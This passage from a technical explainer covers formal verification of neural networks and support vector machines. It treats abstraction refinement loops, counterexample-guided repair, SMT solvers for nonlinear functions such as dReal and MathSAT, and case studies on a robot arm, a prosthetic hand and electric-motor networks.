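Their tool, SAVer, was fast enough for images. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and let every pixel's brightness change by up to a fixed amount on a scale from 0 to 1. Zanella's shorter account, also called *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, gives these results for the Gaussian kernel:

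| Largest change per pixel | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.83% |
| 0.05 | 93.58% |
| 0.06 | 82.21% |
| 0.08 | 48.02% |
| 0.10 | 16.38% |

Each image took about 0.42 seconds, whatever the size of the change. The other images are undecided, so it is hard to say why the percentage falls so steeply after 0.05.

SAVer proved fewer images robust when the classifier was trained on more examples, which Ranzato and Zanella attributed to overfitting. But larger training sets usually produce more support vectors, and each one adds approximation error to the sum, so looser bounds could explain at least part of the drop.

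They also compared SAVer with DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, on 100 MNIST images. For changes of up to 0.03, SAVer proved the classifier with a Gaussian kernel robust on all of them. DeepPoly proved robustness on 80% of the images for a network with logistic activations trained specifically for robustness, and on 10% for an ordinary network. The models were different and some may have been more robust than others, so these figures do not show that SAVer's bounds are tighter. Zanella accepts that a strict comparison is not possible.

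The ten-digit classifier consists of 45 two-class classifiers, one for each pair of digits, which vote on the answer. The same digit may win for every permitted image, but with votes from different pairs. SAVer records only which results are possible for each pair, so it can fail to prove robustness even if its analysis of every pair is exact. A regressor has a single output and no vote, so bounds from affine forms apply to it directly. An engineer could compute these bounds first and use the solver only for claims they leave undecided.

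Leofante and Tacchella verified the stability of a support vector regressor, where stability means robustness for a numerical output. Three years later, Ranzato and Zanella wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied formal and automatic robustness certification for support vector machines before, which may be true of classifiers. Researchers have since used abstract support vector machines to measure how strongly each input affects the result and to certify individual fairness, which requires a classifier to treat similar people alike.

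## What happens when the solver reports a violation?

When the solver returns "satisfiable", running the concrete model on the reported input shows whether the violation is real. If it is spurious, using narrower cells in the abstraction may remove it. Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer, repeats these steps automatically.

### The loop

The loop starts with a cell width p and a refinement rate r, which is a number greater than 1.

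1. Build the abstract model with cells of width p.
2. Ask the solver for a permitted input whose abstract output lies outside [a, b]. If there is none, stop and report that the model is safe.
3. Run the concrete model on the input that the solver found. If the concrete output also lies outside [a, b], stop and report that the model is unsafe.
4. Otherwise, divide p by r and go back to step 1.

One example is the two-neuron network y = σ(2x) + σ(−2x) with the claim 0.8 ≤ y ≤ 1.2, p = 1 and r = 2. The first check can return x = 0.25 with y at about 1.231. This violation is spurious because the concrete output is always 1, so p drops to 0.5. At that width, the second check returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the claim.

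A smaller r means more checks, but the loop may stop with wider cells. With r = 1.1, the cell widths in the example are 1, 0.909 and 0.826, and the third check succeeds with six cells per neuron instead of eight.

If the concrete model is safe with a positive margin, the loop finds a proof given enough computing time. If the model is unsafe, the loop may never end, because the solver can keep returning inputs where the concrete output is just inside its limit. For a network with one hidden layer, where the slack is pC/4, we can fix this by also checking for an output above b + pC/4 or below a − pC/4, which can only be a real violation. If the concrete output exceeds its limit by e somewhere, this check must find a violation once pC/4 is smaller than e. With this check, the loop can only run forever if the concrete output reaches a limit without crossing it.

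In step 3, NeVer runs the concrete network on the midpoints of intervals, because its solver, HySAT, returns an interval for each input instead of a single number. If the midpoints give a safe output, NeVer treats the violation as spurious, although another point in the intervals may be unsafe. This can delay the discovery of a real violation, but it cannot produce a false proof.

### Triggered or guided

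In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed a loop of this kind for checking programs. Their method uses each spurious counterexample to decide how to refine the abstract model, which keeps the model small.

In Pulina and Tacchella's loop, any spurious counterexample narrows every cell of every neuron by the same factor, regardless of what the counterexample looks like. They therefore call their method counterexample-triggered abstraction refinement.

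In the two-neuron network, the counterexample at x = 0.25 uses the cell [0, 1] of the first neuron and the cell [−1, 0] of the second. A guided method could halve only these two cells. The solver would then find a similar violation at x = −0.25, and halving the two cells involved would complete the proof. This takes three checks instead of two, but each neuron ends up with six cells instead of eight, because the outer cells were already good enough. The saving is small here, but it grows with the number of neurons that have little to do with the violation.

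### Bending a bound at the counterexample

Wu and colleagues refine the bounds on S-shaped functions without cutting cells. A spurious counterexample must give at least one neuron a point (z, h) that is off the curve. If the point is above the curve, they add an upper bound made of two straight segments that meet on the curve at the same z. If it is below, they add a lower bound of the same form. They prove that two segments are always enough to exclude the point without excluding any of the curve.

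Suppose the counterexample is x = 0.25, h₁ = 0.73 and h₂ = 0.49. The first neuron's pre-activation is 0.5, where the logistic function is about 0.622, and the second neuron's is −0.5, where it is about 0.378. Both points are too high, so we can add these bounds:

- if z₁ ≤ 0.5 then h₁ ≤ 0.623 + 0.201(z₁ − 0.5)
- if z₁ ≥ 0.5 then h₁ ≤ 0.623 + 0.236(z₁ − 0.5)
- if z₂ ≤ −0.5 then h₂ ≤ 0.378 + 0.172(z₂ + 0.5)
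- if z₂ ≥ −0.5 then h₂ ≤ 0.378 + 0.247(z₂ + 0.5)

Since z₂ = −z₁, adding the bounds shows that y is at most 1.116 for every x between −1 and 1. This proves the upper limit after a single counterexample, with two segments per neuron. Proving the lower limit requires mirrored bounds, which would be added if the solver reported a violation below 0.8. The slopes here are close to the best possible. Wu and colleagues instead use simple formulas, which avoid a search but sometimes give looser slopes.

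Their experiments show how much the choice of place matters. They attached a network that generates sheared images of handwritten digits to a classifier, and looked for the largest distortion at which they could prove that the classifier's answer stayed the same. The generator has 784 logistic neurons in its output layer, one for each pixel. They compared three treatments of these neurons on six combinations of generator and classifier, with a limit of 20 minutes per check:

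| Treatment of the logistic neurons | Average largest distortion proved, across the six combinations |
|---|---|
| One pair of sloped lines, no refinement | 0.106 to 0.139 |
| Two evenly spaced segments per bound from the start | 0.105 to 0.137 |
| Segments added at counterexamples | 0.118 to 0.157 |

The guided method did best on all six combinations. Evenly spaced segments did worse than no refinement on five of them, presumably because the extra cases used up the time. The guided method needed 0.6 to 1.5 rounds of refinement on average. It adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles this limit in each later round, because too few bounds lead to more rounds and too many slow the solver down.

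Counterexamples can also guide the refinement of abstractions that merge neurons. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a method that runs the counterexample through both the original and the merged network. It finds the connection where merging has most changed the product of the weight and the neuron's value, then splits off the neuron at the end of that connection.

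### Guided refinement in NeVer2

Counterexample guidance does not always help. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, added it to NeVer2, a successor of NeVer that handles rectified linear units. NeVer2 is built on pyNeVer and also works with polytopes, using triangles for most units and exact splits for a few.

The guided version first uses triangles everywhere. If the result overlaps the unsafe outputs, NeVer2 picks a point in the overlap and searches for an input that produces it. The triangles add variables that have no counterpart in the input, so NeVer2 cannot recover the input directly from the point. It samples a set of inputs, moves to the one whose output is closest to the point, and repeats. If this search doesn't find a real violation, NeVer2 estimates each neuron's relevance, which is how much the neuron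 contributes to the output at the last input reached. It combines this relevance with the area of the neuron's triangle to choose which neurons to split, then runs the analysis once more.

Demarchi and Guidotti tested two ways of combining relevance and area on nine true claims about aircraft collision-avoidance networks, none of which could be proved with triangles alone. They compared both with NeVer2's existing "mixed" method, which uses no counterexample. All three methods split six neurons. Because the search is random, they repeated each guided run ten times.

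| How the method chooses neurons | Proofs | Total time for the nine claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed: triangle area, layer by layer | 9 of 9 claims | 94 seconds |
| Relevance multiplied by area | 58 of 90 runs | 111 seconds |
| Mixed ranking weighted by relevance | 55 of 90 runs | 93 seconds |

Guided refinement brought no real speed-up and lost many of the proofs. Demarchi and Guidotti attribute this to the way splitting a neuron changes the triangles in later layers. The mixed method measures each layer's triangles after splitting neurons in the earlier layers, while the guided versions use relevance values computed before any splits.

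This result is consistent with that of Wu and colleagues. The mixed method already adapts its choices to the network, so it is a stronger baseline than evenly spaced segments. NeVer2 also had only one round of refinement, whereas a loop could have used a second counterexample to correct a poor choice.

### The robot arm

Pulina and Tacchella tested their loop on the robot-arm network, which takes the six joint angles of a Unimate PUMA 500 as inputs and has three hidden neurons. Training the network on the 141 simulated examples took 0.64 seconds. They wanted the network never to predict a hand position outside the examples' range of ±0.35 metres.

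They started with p = 0.5 and r = 1.1. When NeVer found a real violation, they widened the limits until it could prove the network safe, and then tried to narrow them again.

| Limits, in metres | Result | Checks | Total time | Time in HySAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 s | 1.01 s |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 s | 2.10 s |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 s | 5.66 s |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 s | 4.99 s |
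| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 s | 0.12 s |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 s | 0.13 s |

The loop needed the most refinements close to the boundary between safe and unsafe limits. The proof for ±0.575 took ten refinements, which brought the cell width down to about 0.19, while the proofs for ±0.6 and ±0.65 took none.

The network's most extreme output must be more than 0.55 metres and at most 0.575 metres from zero. The method therefore failed to prove the ±0.35 limits because the network violates them, not because of the abstraction. The method did prove the network safe, as the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* reports, but only for limits about 64% wider than the intended ones.

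Since narrower cells give a closer fit, it might seem quicker to start with them. Pulina and Tacchella tried this for the limits ±0.65, which a single check proves at any of these widths:

| Cell width p | Variables in HySAT | Clauses | Time in HySAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30 seconds |
| 0.005 | 50,774 | 443,400 | about 27 hours |

Each tenfold reduction in width made the encoding roughly ten times as large, but the time rose more than 200-fold in the first step and more than 3,000-fold in the second. Starting with wide cells is therefore much faster, even if the loop has to run a dozen times. The table also shows the drawback of refining every cell at once, since a claim with a very small margin could require all the cells to have widths that the solver cannot handle.

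### Repair

Proving that a network is safe only within ±0.575 metres doesn't help an engineer who needs ±0.35. To address this, Pulina and Tacchella retrained the network, using spurious counterexamples as new training data. They reasoned that if the abstract network breaks its limits on an input, the concrete network may handle that input poorly too.

They first tried this by hand. They took the first spurious counterexample from the check of ±0.575, used the simulator to compute the correct position, added this example to the 141 training examples, and trained a new network. For comparison, they trained ten other networks, each with one randomly chosen input added instead. They then repeated the experiment from the enlarged training set.

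| Examples added | Tightest limits proved with counterexamples | Tightest limits proved with a random input in the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.400 | ±0.470 to ±0.600 |
| 2 | ±0.355 | ±0.400 to ±0.560 |

Training on two well-chosen examples nearly achieved the intended range. If the choice of input made no difference, a network trained on a counterexample would beat all ten others one time in 11, and in both rounds one time in 121. The results are fairly good evidence that the choice matters for one small network, although Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for the effect.

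Engineers often have no simulator to supply the correct output, so automatic repair labels each spurious counterexample with the concrete network's own output. This label may be wrong, but it always lies within the limits, because otherwise the violation would be real. After each spurious counterexample, NeVer adds the labeled example to the training set, retrains the network, narrows the cells and checks the new network.

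| Limits, in metres | Result | Checks | Total time | Training time | Time in HySAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 11 | 9.50 s | 7.31 s | 1.65 s |
| ±0.400 | unsafe | 7 | 6.74 s | 4.68 s | 1.81 s |
| ±0.425 | unsafe | 13 | 24.93 s | 8.74 s | 1.52 s |
| ±0.450 | safe | 3 | 3.11 s | 1.92 s | 1.10 s |

Automatic repair reduced the provable limits from ±0.575 to ±0.45, which is still 28% wider than intended. Manual repair did better with only two new examples, perhaps because the simulator provided correct labels.

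Retraining also doesn't replace refinement. When Pulina and Tacchella kept p at 0.5 and only retrained, NeVer needed 36 checks and 59 seconds to prove ±0.45. By then the new examples amounted to about a quarter of the original training set. Pulina and Tacchella warned of a high risk of overfitting, where the network fits its examples closely but predicts other inputs badly.

Retraining took longer than solving in all four runs, even though this network trains in under a second. According to the blog post, repair is impractical for networks that take a long time to train, but verification without repair would still be useful for them.

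### Why retraining guarantees nothing

Training reduces the error on a finite set of examples, but it doesn't force the network to fit any of them exactly, and it doesn't limit the output between them. It also changes all the weights at once, so fixing the output in one region can make it worse in another. When Pulina and Tacchella added a single example and retrained, NeVer sometimes could not confirm limits it had proved before. A proof applies only to the weights in the abstract model, so every retrained network needs a new proof.

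Repair can go on forever even in a stricter loop that uses real violations and requires each new model to satisfy the property at every counterexample found so far. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies whether this loop always stops.

Their simplest negative example is the model f(x) = θ − x for x between 0 and 1, whose output must never be negative. The only correct repairs have θ ≥ 1. Suppose we start at θ = 0 and always choose the smallest θ that fixes the known counterexamples. If the verifier reports x = 1/6, we set θ to 1/6. It can then report 1/4, then 3/10, and so on. If these values keep increasing but stay below 1/2, θ never gets past 1/2 either. If the verifier had reported the worst violation, x = 1, the first repair would have been enough.

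Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop stops for linear regression models and for single neurons if the verifier always returns a worst violation and the inputs lie in a bounded region such as a box. A worst violation can then always be found at a corner of the region, and there are only finitely many corners. In a network with hidden neurons, the worst violation can be anywhere in the box and can move after each repair. They left open whether the loop always stops in that case, and showed that it may not if the inputs are unbounded.

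In the experiments, verifiers that stopped at the first violation still worked well. Repairing with the worst violation usually took fewer rounds on the two larger groups of networks, but finding that violation took so long that repairing with the first one found was usually faster overall.

### Why not clamp the output?

The blog post calls output limits "kind of boring" to verify, because a program can enforce them without a proof. It can clamp the output, replacing every value above b with b and every value below a with a. For the robot arm, clamping would guarantee the ±0.35 metre limit without a solver or retraining.

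This objection is right if the prediction only has to stay within fixed limits, but clamping doesn't make it correct. Where the original network predicted 0.484 metres instead of 0.17, clamping changes the prediction to 0.35, which is still wrong by 0.18 metres and no longer looks suspicious. Unlike a clamp, the verifier's answer shows the engineer where the network goes wrong.

Clamping to fixed limits also cannot enforce properties that relate an output to a particular input. The blog post describes one of these, local safety, as the subject of a follow-up by Pulina and Tacchella (2012), in *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks*. Local safety roughly requires that an input close to a training example gives an output close to that example's output. For a training example with input s and output t, we can write this as

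if |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, then |y − t| ≤ ε

where δ and ε set what counts as close. The precondition is a small box around s and the postcondition is an interval around t, so the same abstract model and the same loop apply. The robot arm would need 141 checks, one for each training example. A clamp at ±0.35 would still allow the output to jump from one limit to the other within a single small box.

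Leofante and Tacchella later proved stability, a property of this kind, for the support vector regressor that predicts where a thrown ball will land. Huang, Kwiatkowska, Wang and Wu did something similar for much larger image classifiers. They used an SMT solver to check, layer by layer, whether any image in a region around a given image receives a different label. In a second post, *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), the same blogger welcomes this as a more interesting property, but considers it a big limitation that each proof covers only the region around one input.

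## Can the solver handle the nonlinear functions itself?

The methods described so far enclose each curved function in linear bounds so that a solver for linear arithmetic can handle the resulting constraints. Some SMT solvers also accept products, exponentials and sines directly. With these solvers, the engineer writes hⱼ = σ(zⱼ) as a constraint without choosing any cells, and the solver approximates σ itself.

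### What is decidable

A theory is decidable if some program always stops with the correct answer to every question in it. Linear real arithmetic is decidable, and Tarski proved in 1951 that real arithmetic remains decidable with multiplication. In principle, then, a regressor with a polynomial kernel needs no abstraction, but solving the constraints directly is slow in practice. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018), in *Incremental Linearization for Satisfiability and Verification Modulo Nonlinear Arithmetic and Transcendental Functions*, write that most complete solvers for real arithmetic with multiplication use a technique that takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

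Adding the sine function makes the theory undecidable. Constraints can define π as the number q between 3 and 4 with sin(q) = 0, and then sin(qx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number. Constraints with sines can therefore express whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no program can decide that for every equation. The same is true of cosine, which is a shifted sine. The argument works only if x ranges over all real numbers, because sine has only finitely many zeros on a bounded range.

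Logistic neurons and Gaussian kernels need only the exponential. For example, h = σ(z) is equivalent to h·(1 + e^(−z)) = 1. Tarski asked whether real arithmetic stays decidable with the exponential added, and Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that real numbers and their exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that follow from the rules of exponentiation. *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, June 2026) gives a new proof of this result that also assumes Schanuel's conjecture. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still lists decidability with the exponential as a conjecture.

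The difficulty is recognising an exact zero, because computing enough digits can prove that a number is nonzero but never that it is zero. For a logistic network on a closed box of inputs, this matters only if the output touches its limit without crossing it. In every other case, narrowing the cells eventually gives a proof or an actual violation, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true.

### Narrowing intervals

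Pulina and Tacchella's tool uses the solver HySAT. HySAT and its successor, iSAT3, use interval constraint propagation: they keep an interval for each variable and use each constraint to remove values that cannot be part of a solution.

Take the network f(x) = 3σ(4x − 2) − 1 with x between 0 and 1, and the claim that its output is at most 1.8. The solver looks for a violation, y > 1.8, and works backwards:

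1. Since y = 3s − 1, s must be greater than 0.933.
2. Since s = σ(z) and the logistic function is increasing, z must be greater than ln(0.933/0.067) ≈ 2.64.
3. Since z = 4x − 2, x must be greater than 1.16.

No x between 0 and 1 is left, so the claim holds. The crude abstraction 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 had produced a spurious counterexample for this network.

With several neurons, the solver may have to propagate bounds through the constraints more than once. For the two-neuron network y = σ(2x) + σ(−2x) and the claim y ≤ 1.2, the first neuron's output is at most σ(2) ≈ 0.881, so a violation requires the second neuron's output h₂ to exceed 0.319, which means x < 0.379. By symmetry, x > −0.379. The first neuron's output is now at most 0.681, so h₂ must exceed 0.519, which means x < −0.038. By symmetry, x > 0.038, which is a contradiction.

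In this network, each round lowers the upper limit on both neurons' outputs by the margin. The claim y ≤ 1.2 has a margin of 0.2 and takes two rounds, while y ≤ 1.001 would take about 380.

When narrowing makes little progress, the solver cuts an interval in half and examines each half separately. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Splitting also doesn't help with the claim y ≤ 1, because on every piece of the input range longer than a single point, the intervals still allow a sum slightly above 1. The solver therefore stops when its boxes reach a minimum size and returns a box that may or may not contain a solution. If it rounds all interval endpoints outwards, a result of "unsatisfiable" still proves that no solution exists.

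### Solving up to a tolerance

The solver dReal also uses interval propagation, but it attaches a precise meaning to the inconclusive answer. It is δ-complete, which means that for a tolerance δ > 0 chosen in advance, it returns one of two answers:

- the constraints are unsatisfiable
- the δ-weakening of the constraints is satisfiable

The δ-weakening loosens each constraint by δ. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ, and x > 0 becomes x > −δ. If the original constraints have no solution but the weakened ones do, dReal may return either unsat or δ-sat, and both are correct. The solver therefore never has to decide whether a number is exactly zero, and if the variables have bounded ranges, the procedure always stops in principle, even when the constraints include sines.

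We can write a violation of y ≤ 1.001 in the two-neuron network as the single inequality σ(2x) + σ(−2x) > 1.001, which weakens to σ(2x) + σ(−2x) > 1.001 − δ. The sum is always 1, so for any δ below 0.001 the weakened inequality has no solution and dReal must return "unsatisfiable". With δ = 0.01, dReal may report a solution even though the claim is true. For the claim y ≤ 1, it may report a solution for any positive δ, however small.

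If we instead use a separate equation for each neuron, each equation has its own tolerance and the errors add up through the output weights, much like the errors from cells. The engineer can interpret both answers the same way as with cells, but sets a tolerance instead of a cell width, and dReal determines where to divide the ranges.

### Adding linear bounds on demand

The solver MathSAT takes a route closer to conservative abstraction, which Cimatti and colleagues call incremental linearization:

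1. Replace each nonlinear term with an uninterpreted function, a symbol whose only rule is that equal inputs give equal outputs.
2. Solve the linear problem that remains. If it has no solution, neither does the original problem.
3. Otherwise, compare the value that the solution gives each nonlinear term with the true value.
4. If a value is wrong, add a linear constraint that excludes it and go back to step 2.

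Suppose the solver proposes x = 2 and e^x = 5. The true value is about 7.389, so 5 is too low. The tangent at x = 2 is a valid lower bound, but it has irrational coefficients. MathSAT therefore takes the tangent to a Taylor polynomial that runs just below the exponential. Cimatti and colleagues give this bound for x = 2:

e^x > 155/21 + (331/45)(x − 2)

The two fractions are about 7.381 and 7.356. The bound excludes the proposed value and holds for every x, so it also excludes wrong values at other inputs. If the proposed value is too high, MathSAT adds chords between x = 2 and nearby points it has used before. It first tries simpler facts, for example that e^x is positive, increasing and greater than x + 1 whenever x is not 0.

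Products get similar treatment. If the solver proposes u = 2, w = 3 and uw = 7, MathSAT can use the identity

uw − (3u + 2w − 6) = (u − 2)(w − 3).

The product is therefore above the plane 3u + 2w − 6 when u and w are both above or both below their proposed values, and below it when one is above and the other below. At u = 2, the product equals 2w. These constraints are linear, and they force uw = 6 at the proposed point.

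A "satisfiable" answer needs more care, because the solution may contain irrational numbers that the linear solver cannot represent. MathSAT computes a narrow rational interval around the true value of each exponential or sine, then checks whether the constraints hold for every combination of values in these intervals. If they do, a real solution exists, even though MathSAT has not computed it exactly. If they don't, MathSAT tightens the intervals or adds more bounds, and it may never finish.

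| Method | "Unsatisfiable" | "Satisfiable" | Always stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction with fixed cells | proof | may be spurious | yes |
| Interval propagation | proof | may be spurious | yes, with a minimum box size |
| δ-complete solving | proof | true up to δ | yes, on bounded ranges |
| Incremental linearization | proof | real solution | no |

Cimatti and colleagues argue that many practical problems don't need full precision everywhere, so it helps to add bounds only where a candidate solution requires them. But a general-purpose solver is at a disadvantage with neural networks because it must approximate two nonlinear operations for each logistic neuron, an exponential and a division, whereas an abstraction built for the logistic function encloses the whole curve in one step.

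### A prosthetic hand

In their study of prosthetic-hand control, Guidotti and colleagues present conservative abstraction and direct solving as two options, and use dReal. Their model converts readings from muscle sensors on the forearm into motor commands. It is a weighted sum of cosines,

f(x) = w₁√2·cos(ω₁·x + β₁) + … + w_D√2·cos(ω_D·x + β_D),

where ωᵢ·x is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. A program draws the frequencies ωᵢ and shifts βᵢ at random, and training only sets the weights wᵢ. With enough cosines, the model approximates one with a Gaussian kernel.

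In one example, the predicted grip fell to zero at about twice the muscle activity recorded in training, so squeezing harder would have made the hand let go. Recording more training data at such high force would risk straining and tiring users.

To state the property, they drew a straight line through the space of sensor readings. If r is the average reading at rest and a is the average reading during an action such as a power grasp, the points on the line are r + t(a − r). At t = 0 the user is at rest, and at t = 1 the activity matches the training data. The property is

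if t ≥ 1 then f(r + t(a − r)) ≥ 1.

Along this line every cosine depends only on t, so the solver has only one input to search. The formula sets no upper limit on t, but no such model could satisfy it for every t, because the average of a sum of cosine waves approaches zero as t grows. The property only makes sense up to the strongest signal the sensors can record.

The repair loop works as follows:

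1. For each action, ask dReal for a value of t ≥ 1 at which the output is below 1.
2. If there is one, generate artificial sensor readings around that point, with the same spread as the real readings for the action.
3. Label these readings with roughly the output that a straight line from rest through full activation would give.
4. Retrain the model and check again.

When dReal finds no more unsafe points, Guidotti and colleagues consider the model correct "within the approximation defined by δ". This is more cautious than necessary, because an "unsatisfiable" answer from dReal is exact. However, their pseudocode decides whether to stop based only on the result for the last action, so taken literally it could end without rechecking an earlier action after retraining.

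They compared this repair with a simpler one that tests the output at points 0.001 apart, up to the sensors' limit, and proves nothing about the values in between. Eighteen able-bodied people wore a bracelet with eight sensors and moved a virtual hand on a screen to match a target position, which they had to hold for 1.5 seconds within a 15-second limit.

In the first experiment, with six people, the success rates of the original and repaired controllers did not differ significantly. In the second, with 12 people, the researchers multiplied the controller's output by 0.75, so users had to push beyond t = 1 to reach the target.

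| Controller, second experiment | Successful tasks | Share of time at the required output | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not repaired | 14.58% | 12.76% | none |
| Repaired with dReal | 46.53% | 46.79% | 16.7 s |
| Repaired with sampled points | 45.83% | 42.59% | 14.1 s |

Both repairs roughly tripled the success rate, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that retraining at high muscle activity helps, but it doesn't show that the proof had any practical benefit. The proved property may not have been enough to reach the targets, because an output of at least 1 becomes at least 0.75 after the reduction, and the 15% tolerance presumably required 0.85. If so, the extra success came from the artificial examples, which taught the model to keep increasing its output.

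The proof also covers only readings on the line. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue or extreme flexion would move the readings away from it. They expect similar outputs for nearby readings because cosines are smooth, but they do not prove this.

Zakrzewski's grid method could turn the sampled check into a proof, and with a single input the number of grid points stays manageable. We can calculate an upper bound K on the slope of f along the line by adding up the largest slopes of the weighted cosines. If every sampled value is at least 1 + 0.0005K and the samples reach both ends of the range, the property holds over the whole range.

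### Repair by linear programming

The same researchers later dropped both dReal and retraining. In *Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization* (Guidotti, Leofante et al., 2019), they adjust the weights directly. For a fixed input x, every cosine in the model is a constant, so the output is a linear function of the weights. Finding better weights is then a linear program, which means minimising a linear function under linear constraints.

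The program minimises a combination of the size of the weight changes and the error on part of the training data. The constraints require an output of 0 at rest, close to full activation at the centre of each action's readings, and at least full activation at every unsafe point found so far. The program looks for the most unsafe point for each action, adds a constraint for it, solves for new weights and repeats.

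Unlike retraining, this forces the model to be correct at every known unsafe point. It is also deterministic once the training data and cosines are fixed, and it needs no artificial readings. The researchers tested it on data from 18 people, with 320 readings each:

| Training readings in the cost | Cosines | Mean squared error before | After | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every 10th | 10 | 0.0140 | 0.4370 | 7 s |
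| every 10th | 100 | 0.0012 | 0.0025 | 40 s |
| every 10th | 300 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 179 s |
| every 50th | 300 | 0.0005 | 0.0157 | 110 s |

A model with only ten cosines was not flexible enough to satisfy the constraints and still fit the data. When the objective included only every 100th reading, three in total, numerical problems made the repair fail on all 18 datasets for models with 200 or more cosines.

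The paper's safety check tests only evenly spaced points on the line, so its claim that the repaired controller is "mathematically guaranteed to be safe" holds only at those points. An engineer could keep the linear program and replace the check with dReal or the slope bound, which would prove that the final model is safe.

### Electric-motor networks

The cosine model had one free input. Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina (2023), in *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested general-purpose solvers on networks with more inputs. They used 185 hours of sensor recordings from an electric motor to train networks that predict two temperatures and the torque from nine other measurements. The networks had either one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, or two hidden layers of 16 and 8 or 32 and 16 neurons. They built each architecture in three versions,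 with rectified linear, logistic or hyperbolic tangent activations.

The property was stability around a given input. Here ε is the largest change allowed in any input, and δ is the largest difference allowed between each output and its reference value, not dReal's tolerance. Each activation function was tested with 30 queries, which used three values of ε and two of δ, and each solver had an hour per query.

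| Solver | Rectified linear | Logistic | Hyperbolic tangent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathSAT | 29 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| cvc5 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Z3 | 26 of 30 | not supported | not supported |
| Yices 2 | 26 of 30 | not supported | not supported |

The gap between 29 and 7 is partly due to the mix of queries. With δ = 0.1, MathSAT found violations in all 15 queries on rectified networks but settled none of the queries on logistic networks. With δ = 1, it proved 14 of 15 claims on rectified networks and 7 of 15 on logistic ones. The claims with δ = 1 are weak because the researchers had scaled the data to a range of length 1 or 2.

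The violations are surprising because some occurred when the inputs could change by only 0.001, which would require the output to change a hundred times as fast as the inputs. The limits may have been centred on something other than the network's own output, such as the measured value.

For the claims with δ = 1, MathSAT's times show how much the logistic function adds:

| Hidden neurons | ε | Rectified linear | Logistic |
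|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.035 s | 2.4 s |
| 16 | 0.1 | 4.6 s | 6.1 s |
| 16 and 8 | 0.001 | 0.055 s | 209 s |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.045 s | 1,475 s |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.072 s | over an hour |

Guidotti and colleagues conclude that functions such as the logistic are still too complex for most solvers. They deliberately used a plain encoding and default settings, which leaves room for improvement. For example, they defined the hyperbolic tangent as a fraction with e^z and e^(−z) in both its numerator and denominator. Writing it as 2σ(2z) − 1 would need only one exponential per neuron and might be easier to solve.

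The evaluation did not include dReal or conservative abstraction, but we can estimate how well a simple bound would work on the claim that took MathSAT 1,475 seconds. Because the logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, changing each input by up to 0.001 can change an output by at most 0.001·S/4, where S is the sum of the absolute products of input and output weights over all 9 × 32 = 288 paths from an input to that output. For this bound to reach 1, S would have to be at least 4,000, or about 14 per path on average. Weights that large would be unusual in a network trained on scaled data. If the limits were centred on the network's own output, this bound would probably have proved the claim with a few hundred multiplications.

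## How large a network can be verified?

The 2010 robot-arm network had three hidden neurons. In principle, any SMT solver for linear real arithmetic could have checked its abstract model instead of HySAT. Pulina and Tacchella compared the available solvers in 2011 and, more extensively, in 2012.

### The limit at about 20 neurons

The first comparison showed that these constraints were hard for the best solvers of the time. A year later, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) called verifying perceptrons an "outstanding challenge" for SMT solvers, although the solvers were improving steadily. According to Leofante and colleagues, the networks in these early studies had tens of activation functions. *Reluplex* gives a similar limit of one hidden layer with 10 to 20 neurons for the dedicated tools that existed before 2017.

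The studies covered more than fixed output limits. Besides this global property and the local one, which concerns a small box around one input, the 2012 paper considered global sensitivity, meaning how strongly the output can react to a small change of input anywhere in the domain. With linear constraints, we can check sensitivity by giving the solver two copies of the network, with inputs x and x′ and outputs y and y′, and asserting

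- |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i
- |y − y′| > ε

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no two inputs within δ of each other have outputs more than ε apart. But this check uses two copies of the network, each with its own cells. If the network has three neurons with eight cells each, one copy allows up to 512 combinations of cells, and two copies allow up to 262,144.

That exponential growth is the main reason for the limit. The early encodings also gave a general-purpose solver the cells of every neuron at once, whether or not the proof needed them. Later tools verified much larger networks by splitting neurons only when necessary and using algorithms designed for neural networks.

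### Reluplex

Reluplex is an SMT solver with a built-in constraint for the rectified linear unit, r(z) = max(0, z). It handles this function exactly, so it needs no abstraction and produces no spurious counterexamples. An ordinary solver can also handle the function exactly by splitting cases, but with n units it might have to examine 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Reluplex delays these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that starts from a trial assignment and corrects variables that are out of bounds. Reluplex also allows the assignment to violate the rectified linear units temporarily, and fixes these violations one by one.

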